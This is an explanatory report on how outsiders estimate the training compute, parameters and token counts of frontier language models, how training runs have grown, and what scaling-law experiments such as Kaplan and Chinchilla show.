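When nothing is known about a model's hardware or cost, outsiders can still estimate its training compute from its public test scores. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models. It collected scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, both for these models and for models with known training compute. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute and read off the compute that matched the target model's score. It then took the median across all the tests.

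Because methods improve with time, Epoch fitted the curves only to models that were at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch measured the error in its method by removing one model with known compute at a time and estimating that model's compute from the rest. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with an actual figure of 3.8 × 10^25. It gave nearly double the actual figure for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, compared with an actual 1.0 × 10^24.

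The DeepSeek-V2 result shows that the method cannot distinguish a larger training run from better training techniques. The model performed better than its compute would suggest, so the method overestimated that compute. For this reason, Epoch did not use it on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models. Epoch also excluded reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they reason before answering. It gives no numerical estimate for these models, judging only that they probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

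Claude 3.5 Sonnet's test scores suggest a training compute of about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly consistent with Dario Amodei's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This gives some support to the method for models from 2024, when most frontier models still answered without long reasoning.

Compute estimates inferred from test scores can't be used as evidence that compute produces ability, because anyone who plots test scores against them will find a close relationship whether or not it does. Any comparison across released models has to leave these estimates out.

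Many estimates also depend on one another. Epoch supports its figure for Claude 3 Opus partly by noting that the model's compute was similar to GPT-4's. The start-up Inflection said that its 2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, but converting that percentage to FLOP requires an accurate figure for GPT-4. Epoch's GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is based on hardware and training time. If that estimate were wrong by half, several others would need to change too.

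### Prices and serving speed

A model's price contains information about its size, because each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. Suppose a developer charges $5 per million input tokens, as Anthropic did for its later Opus 4 models. To get from the price to the size, an analyst has to

1. subtract the profit margin to find the cost of the computation;
2. divide the cost by the hourly price of a chip;
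3. multiply the resulting time by peak speed and utilisation to get operations;
4. divide by 2 and by a million tokens to get active parameters.

Outsiders used to mostly guess the margin, but Anthropic's securities filing has narrowed the range. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that margin, the computation costs $0.75, which buys 22 minutes of an H100 at $2 per hour. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, the chip performs 5.3 × 10^17 operations in that time, so the model would have about 270 billion active parameters.

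If the company serves the model in 8-bit format instead, the same calculation gives 530 billion. Assuming a margin of 70% rather than 85% would also double the estimate. The 85% figure is an average over the company's whole business, including subscriptions, so it may not apply to any one model. The margin may also differ between input tokens and output tokens, which cost more to generate.

Outsiders can use a model's generation speed to estimate a limit on its total parameters. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a server has to fetch all of the model's parameters from memory at each step of generation, although each token uses only the active ones. This is because the server handles many requests at once, which together use nearly every expert. The server also has to fetch the stored record of each conversation so far.

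Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* lists the memory speed of Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 rack as 576 terabytes per second. If a model on one rack generates each user's tokens one at a time, at 80 per second, each token can take at most 12.5 milliseconds, enough time to read 7.2 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, the model can have at most 7.2 trillion parameters.

The limit is loose. It doubles if the model uses 4-bit parameters. Many developers also use speculative decoding, in which a predictor that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step, so a model that produces 80 tokens per second may run far fewer than 80 steps per second. Epoch warns that its serving estimates depend on choices like these, and that outsiders know little about the design of closed frontier models. Epoch uses the open-weight Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in.

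Training compute depends on active parameters, so an analyst who has estimated a model's total parameters from its speed must then guess what share is active. That share was about one in six in the leaked GPT-4 figures, and it is one in 18 in DeepSeek-V3 and one in 32 in Kimi K2. At those ratios, a model with 7.2 trillion total parameters could have anywhere from about 220 billion to 1.1 trillion active ones.

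Converting model size into training compute makes these errors larger. Analysts usually assume that the number of training tokens is proportional to the number of active parameters. Compute then grows with the square of model size, so a twofold error in size becomes a fourfold error in compute. At 60 tokens per active parameter, the 270-billion and 530-billion estimates above correspond to 2.6 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. At 120 tokens per parameter, both compute figures would double. Prices and speed are therefore more useful for checking an estimate than for producing one.

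### A company's total chip supply

The broadest approach is to estimate how many chips a company has, then how many of them one training run could have used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the first step. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that the capacity added each year had the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling one or two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It then divides the power by what each type of chip draws to get the number of chips. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A chip with twice the H100's 8-bit speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

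A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. This is close to the estimate from power, which is reassuring because the two methods use mostly different inputs. They agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

The figures for Anthropic are less certain. Epoch's main input is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a company may have reasons to slant its account of a rival. Anthropic also uses three kinds of chip, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but Epoch found that raising the assumed share of Amazon's chips from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents. Separate evidence on two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, accounts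 for 500,000 to 700,000 of them. Anthropic's reported spending fits less well, because it was only 42% of OpenAI's for the year, while the power figures would suggest about 75%. Epoch thinks this could be because Anthropic's chips were cheaper, or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

Outsiders must then estimate what share of the company's computing supply went to one run, and they have little evidence for this. A million H100-equivalents working for three months at 40% utilisation could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in 8-bit format, or 3 × 10^27 in 16-bit. These figures are very loose upper bounds, because no company would give its whole supply to one model for that long.

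In 2025, Josh You of Epoch used OpenAI's chip supply to explain why GPT-5 was not a giant model. He told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. OpenAI would probably have had to tie up about half of its chips for three months while also needing them for customers and experiments, which he thought would have been irresponsible. The argument is good evidence against a very large run when chips are scarce, but it weakens as supply grows.

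Tom's Hardware, citing a filing, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27% of it, and at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. The filing does not divide that sum further. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% of peak 16-bit throughput, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million and a run of 10^27 about $1.6 billion. Anthropic could have afforded either, so outsiders can't tell from its budget which it chose.

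### The Claude estimates after Anthropic's statement

Before December 2026, analysts' guesses for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ranged from about 5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Analysts based these guesses mainly on chip supply. For example, 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Some analysts thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might have used about as much. For the earlier and smaller Opus 4 models, Vladimir Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI gave a lower estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for the first Opus 4, which it labelled speculative. It scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was likely.

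Anthropic's statement, with its ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most 2026 Claude models, led Nesov to revise his Opus figures the next day, in his reply to backslashN. The last two rows of this table follow from the others by the usual rule:

| Nesov's assumptions for Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, in H100s | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |
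| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Implied training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Implied pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

He first considered simply halving his estimate of the model's active parameters, which would follow if compute was a quarter of what he had thought and the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same. But a model that small would be cheap to serve, so Anthropic's profit margins would be higher than the evidence suggests unless its chips ran at only about 30% utilisation. He preferred to change several assumptions moderately.

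The revised estimate is best seen as one plausible combination of assumptions, because Anthropic's statement does not show which of the original assumptions was wrong. The new figures are consistent with one another, but so were the old ones. Another analyst could keep the 8-bit format and assume 6,250 H100s for six months instead of 50,000 for three, which comes to about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP and also stays under the ceiling.

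The statement names no models, so it does not strictly refute any single estimate. But if the Opus 4 models had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the larger Mythos and Fable models would presumably have taken at least as much. Only small models would then be under the ceiling, which does not fit Sam McCandlish's description of the group, so the old Opus estimate is probably wrong. Epoch's range for the first Opus 4 spans the ceiling. That model came out in 2025, so the statement applies to it only if the 2026 versions were built on the same base model.

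The Mythos estimates could still be right, since Mythos and Fable may be among the exceptions. But they shared assumptions with the Opus estimate, and Nesov has also applied his revision to Fable 5.0, for which he supposes a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 16-bit training. He now expects the model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit format, rather than the 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit he had expected before. The statement doesn't cover GPT-5.5, and OpenAI may have made different choices about number format and model size. Still, anyone who reached 10^27 for GPT-5.5 by assuming 8-bit training now has less reason to trust that figure.

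The known errors were all overestimates, as one would expect if Anthropic's methods had improved faster than outsiders assumed. An analyst who borrows typical values from older or less efficient models will tend to overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient developer.

### Why token counts are harder to infer

Outsiders can estimate training compute from the chips, electricity and money it requires, because suppliers, investors and power companies each see part of what a company uses. This evidence reveals little about the number of training tokens, since a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about the same chips for the same time whether it trains a large model on a moderate amount of text or a smaller one on much more.

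Outsiders usually infer the number of training tokens by dividing the compute estimate by six times the estimated number of active parameters, which combines the errors in both estimates. If the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.2 and the parameter estimate by a factor of two, the token count could be wrong by a factor of more than four.

When analysts have no parameter estimate, they assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. Experiments can show which ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but developers often depart from it because a smaller model trained on more tokens costs less to serve. For a popular model, the savings can exceed the extra cost of training. Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 training tokens per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3 had 400 and Qwen3-235B-A22B had about 1,600. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, Llama's ratio would mean about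 25 trillion tokens and Qwen's about 165 trillion.

Developers may also return to an old base model and pretrain it further. Nesov thinks the loss records of both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest this. If so, successive releases can have the same size and price but different numbers of training tokens, and not all of them will be near the ratio the estimate assumes.

Even a correct token total would not show how much text the developer had collected. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens three times gives the same token count, and takes the same compute, as training it on 30 trillion once. The total also includes any text that other models wrote or rephrased, as in Kimi K2's training data, and only the developer knows how much there was.

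## How fast training runs have grown, and what limits them

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Over that period, training compute for the five largest models of the day grew by a factor of about 10,000. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year, which compounds over six years to a factor of between about 4,000 and 47,000.

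### The largest runs

Epoch AI tested the trend in a 2024 study. It started from GPT-3, released in May 2020, and calculated how large GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra should have been. The first and last rows of this table extend the calculation to two other very large runs.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 (stated by Google) | 4 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
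| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 (estimate) | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |

xAI's training run for Grok 4 was still the largest in Epoch AI's records in mid-2026. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

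The Grok 4 figure includes post-training, which makes it less comparable with the others. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, so including the rest hardly changed the total. xAI presented Grok 4 as using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Counting only pretraining would roughly halve Grok 4's total and reduce growth since GPT-3 to about 3.7 times a year.

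The growth rate also depends on which models one counts. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, the compute used to train notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between 2017 and 2024, because early ones were small and were catching up with larger AI models. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year after mid-2020. For the ten largest AI models of any kind, the factor has been about 4.2 a year since 2018.

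There is little data on the size of training runs since Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The highest guess for Claude Mythos was about a quarter of that. Growth may have slowed, or a developer may have completed a larger run without disclosing it.

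### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they work, so their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The product of the three rates is 3.6, a little below the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because it does not have all three numbers for every model. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch has figures for only 22 models.

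The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than their compute, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar.

Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A developer who wants to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, and that a run keeps whatever it started with. What the developer wants to maximise is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. For a run of length *T* that ends on the release date, it is proportional to

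*T* × e^(−*gT*)

and is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. This makes *g* the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and would reach that length around May 2027, although the 90% range stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

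Faster progress in training methods shortens the optimal training run. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the optimal run would last less than six months. This calculation matters less for a developer that continues pretraining an old base model, since it can adopt new methods without starting again.

Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about threefold unless developers added chips faster. That will be difficult, because the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. OpenAI has grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at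 the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its annual spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

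Large training runs are also easier to carry out in a single data centre, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, no other site will be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

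These sites are already big enough for much larger training runs than any publicly known. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could train 23 GPT-4-scale models every month. If its owner used all of Colossus 2 for a single run, it could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, or nine times Grok 4's total.

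### The turn away from larger pretraining

Each major GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Many people expected GPT-5 to continue the pattern, which would have meant a pretraining run of about 10^27 FLOP.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes how AI companies had stopped releasing large models by December 2024. Google had not released one since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 but then removed the date from its website, and its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet was beating its previous top model on several tests. Bloomberg and The Information reported that large training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the companies.

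OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI groups it with Grok 3 in a "next generation" of scale above GPT-4. Many people found it disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

One reason was the cost of serving large models. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5. Some analysts guess that GPT-4.5 had about 8 trillion total parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of more than a dozen of the eight-chip H100 servers common at the time. The model would therefore have been slow and expensive to run, which would also have hampered reinforcement learning.

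Another reason was that post-training offered more improvement for the money. Training a model to reason had cost a small fraction of what pretraining cost, and OpenAI could do it on a base model that was cheap to run. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspects that xAI tried to "brute force" a result without the better algorithms its rivals had developed.

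Chips were scarce too. Training a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require about fivefold growth each year, which he thinks might be feasible. The chip shortage explains the size of GPT-5 better than it explains why some expected models weren't released in 2024, since Anthropic reportedly finished training Claude 3.5 Opus.

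Sources disagree about why Anthropic never released the model. SemiAnalysis reported that it performed well, and that Anthropic used it to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's outputs. Understanding AI doubts that this fully explains the decision, because a company with a dramatically better model could have sold it at a high price, as OpenAI did with its $200-a-month subscription. Dario Amodei also contradicted SemiAnalysis, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". If he is right, Anthropic did not use the unreleased model to train Sonnet, and disappointing performance or high serving costs become more likely explanations.

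Pretraining began to improve again in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing little difference among models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Prices suggest that at least some of the new models are bigger. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, and Claude Mythos cost five times as much as Opus. But price is weak evidence of size, and better methods can also improve a base model. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's improvement mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without separating their effects.

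Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect another attempt at 10^27 FLOP of pretraining until 2027. His forecast still looks reasonable, and it fits Vladimir Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for the trend

Epoch fits the fivefold trend to models that were among the five with the most training compute when they were released, so a developer that gets good results from smaller runs drops out of the sample. The trend line can keep rising even if some of the best models fall further below it. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP therefore doesn't contradict the trend.

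Those models used far less compute than the trend predicts. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model of June 2024, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Two years of fivefold annual growth would multiply that by 25, to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, but a 2026 model under Anthropic's ceiling took less than three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's estimate is based on test scores and could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but that is not nearly enough to close the gap. The comparison doesn't apply to Mythos or Fable if they are among the exceptions.

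The statement also casts doubt on the most recent part of the trend line. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude Opus 4 partly on the possibility that it was similar in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. When analysts fill gaps by assuming that a new model is about as large as its rivals, their estimates partly assume the trend they are supposed to test.

A company's total compute can grow much faster than its largest training run. OpenAI's fourfold growth covers all its chips, including those used to serve customers and to run experiments to develop better training methods.

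### The supply of text

Training datasets have grown more slowly than compute. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, a 120-fold increase, or about 2.6 times a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion in 2026, so the largest published figures have stopped rising, at least for now.

Many people already worried in 2023 that training text would run out. That year Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told an interviewer that the data situation was "still quite good". A year later he told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because compute was growing but there was only one internet.

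The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), also from Epoch AI. It estimates the usable stock of public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes low-quality pages and already allows for training on the rest several times, so it needs no further adjustment for repetition. The paper forecasts that the largest training runs will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Developers who train smaller models on extra text would reach that limit sooner. In the paper's most extreme scenario, where models train on a hundred times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the text would have run out in 2025.

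An earlier version of the paper, from 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Developers have kept training better models. The 2024 version had already moved the date back, because new research showed that carefully filtered web pages worked about as well as books and articles, and that models could usefully train on the same text more than once.

The 2024 forecast has not yet been confirmed or refuted. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about 12% of the central estimate of the stock, which is 300 trillion, so the extreme scenario has not happened among models with published figures. If datasets had kept growing 2.6 times a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. The lack of growth since then and Anthropic's statement both suggest a later date, since a smaller run needs less text.

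These token counts also include repeated and machine-written text, which uses up none of the stock.

### Repeated text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested how repeating training data affects a model's performance. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, varying the amount of distinct text and the number of passes over it. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes over 44 billion tokens, and an identical model on one pass over 178 billion distinct tokens. The model trained on repeated data had a loss only 0.5% higher.

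They then fitted a formula to the results. If a model sees *U* distinct tokens once and then repeats them *R* more times, the training is worth about as much as

*U* × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4)))

tokens of fresh text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, 16 passes about 10.6 times and 40 passes about 15 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. The first few repeats are therefore nearly as good as new text, but by the fortieth pass the model learns very little.

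Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes over the data eventually made the loss worse, because the models memorised the text. They then used about 30 times the normal weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with enough compute, this would match the usual approach trained on about five times as much data. Frontier datasets are more than 100,000 times larger than theirs, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

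### Synthetic text

Developers can have a model rewrite a training text instead of repeating it. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI compared the two methods on a test of factual recall. A model trained on the original text ten times answered 23.8% of the questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9%. The rewrites contained no new facts, so the gain must have come from the varied wording. The result provides little evidence about reasoning, which the test does not measure.

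*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from over 1,000 trained models. Training on rewritten web text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. A mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. Training only on textbook-style material written entirely by a model led to a higher loss on many kinds of text. Using a larger model to write the synthetic text did not reliably help.

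Developers of open-weight models train on large amounts of text written by other models. For Qwen3, Alibaba had its earlier models write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code. It also used a vision-language model to extract text from PDF documents, which adds human writing that ordinary web collection misses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish how much model-written text they use to train their best models.

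Generating synthetic text with a model the same size as the one being trained adds about a third to the compute needed to train on that text, and more if the developer discards many drafts. Developers can therefore partly make up for a shortage of text by spending more on chips.

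## Controlled experiments on scale and prediction error

The most direct evidence that more compute and text improve a language model comes from scaling experiments. Researchers train many models with the same design and source of text, varying only the numbers of parameters and training tokens. They fit a curve to the models' losses and use it to predict the loss of a larger model. Because only scale varies, these experiments can show that increasing it causes loss to fall.

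### How a scaling experiment works

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent example from Meta. The team trained models of 15 sizes, from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, on between 316 million and 316 billion tokens, using 134 combinations of model size and token count. For each combination they chose a suitable learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, so that poor settings would not distort the comparison. They fitted formulas to the smaller runs and checked the predictions against larger, held-out runs, including three of about 10^22 FLOP.

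The curve that usually fits is a power law:

loss = floor + constant / compute^exponent

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The rest is called the reducible loss, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor. If the exponent is 0.18, for example, the factor is 0.66. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line that is easy to extend to larger runs. However, slopes differ between experimental setups, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

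### More parameters or more text

Under the 6 × parameters × tokens rule for training compute, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the size of a model halves the amount of text it can train on.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured how prediction error, or loss, changes with scale, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other factors were not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network had little effect, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute^0.73. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

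Developers then trained very large models on little text for their size. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In the second of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more text so that total compute stayed the same. At each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too little text. The model size with the lowest loss grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49. The other two methods gave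 exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a large text collection, and scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. The test was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better version of the training algorithm. They also warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

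### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run, when the rate was still high. The short runs therefore showed a higher loss than they would have on a schedule that matched their length.

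Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They first reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed one thing at a time. Their starting point was the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before a correction for batch size brought it down to 0.73. These are the results on one of their two datasets:

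| Change to the experiment | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Settings close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser settings, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment but about 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. In the Kaplan setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the optimal total training length for some small models. Both mistakes mainly affect small models, so they tilt the fitted line and lead to wrong predictions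 for large ones.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network processes. These parameters make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one. When Pearce and Song restricted Hoffmann's formula to small models and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

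Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 switching to the Chinchilla balance was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute, assuming that developers had been following the mistaken Kaplan rule.

### The Chinchilla formula

The third method was to fit a single formula for loss to all the runs. With *N* for parameters and *D* for training tokens, it is

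loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

where *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7. The first term, *E*, is the floor, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and it would shrink to zero in an infinitely large model. The third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. The formula assumes that the text is fresh, and repeated text is worth somewhat less.

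| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the usual rule | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited size adds very little to its prediction error, but its shortage of training text adds a lot. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the error by 0.03, while its additional training text lowers it by 0.09.

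Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were wrong. The team, at Epoch AI, recovered the data for 245 runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. After leaving out five outliers, they fitted the same kind of formula and got

loss = 1.817 + 482.0 / *N*^0.348 + 2085 / *D*^0.366

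Hoffmann and colleagues have since confirmed that their fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. They also rounded the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which did not match the other two methods or Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants imply about 20, and they give a predicted loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage is about half as large as before. Chinchilla's two penalties are now 0.081 and 0.075. Because the two exponents are nearly the same, the penalties should be close to equal when model size and training data are well balanced.

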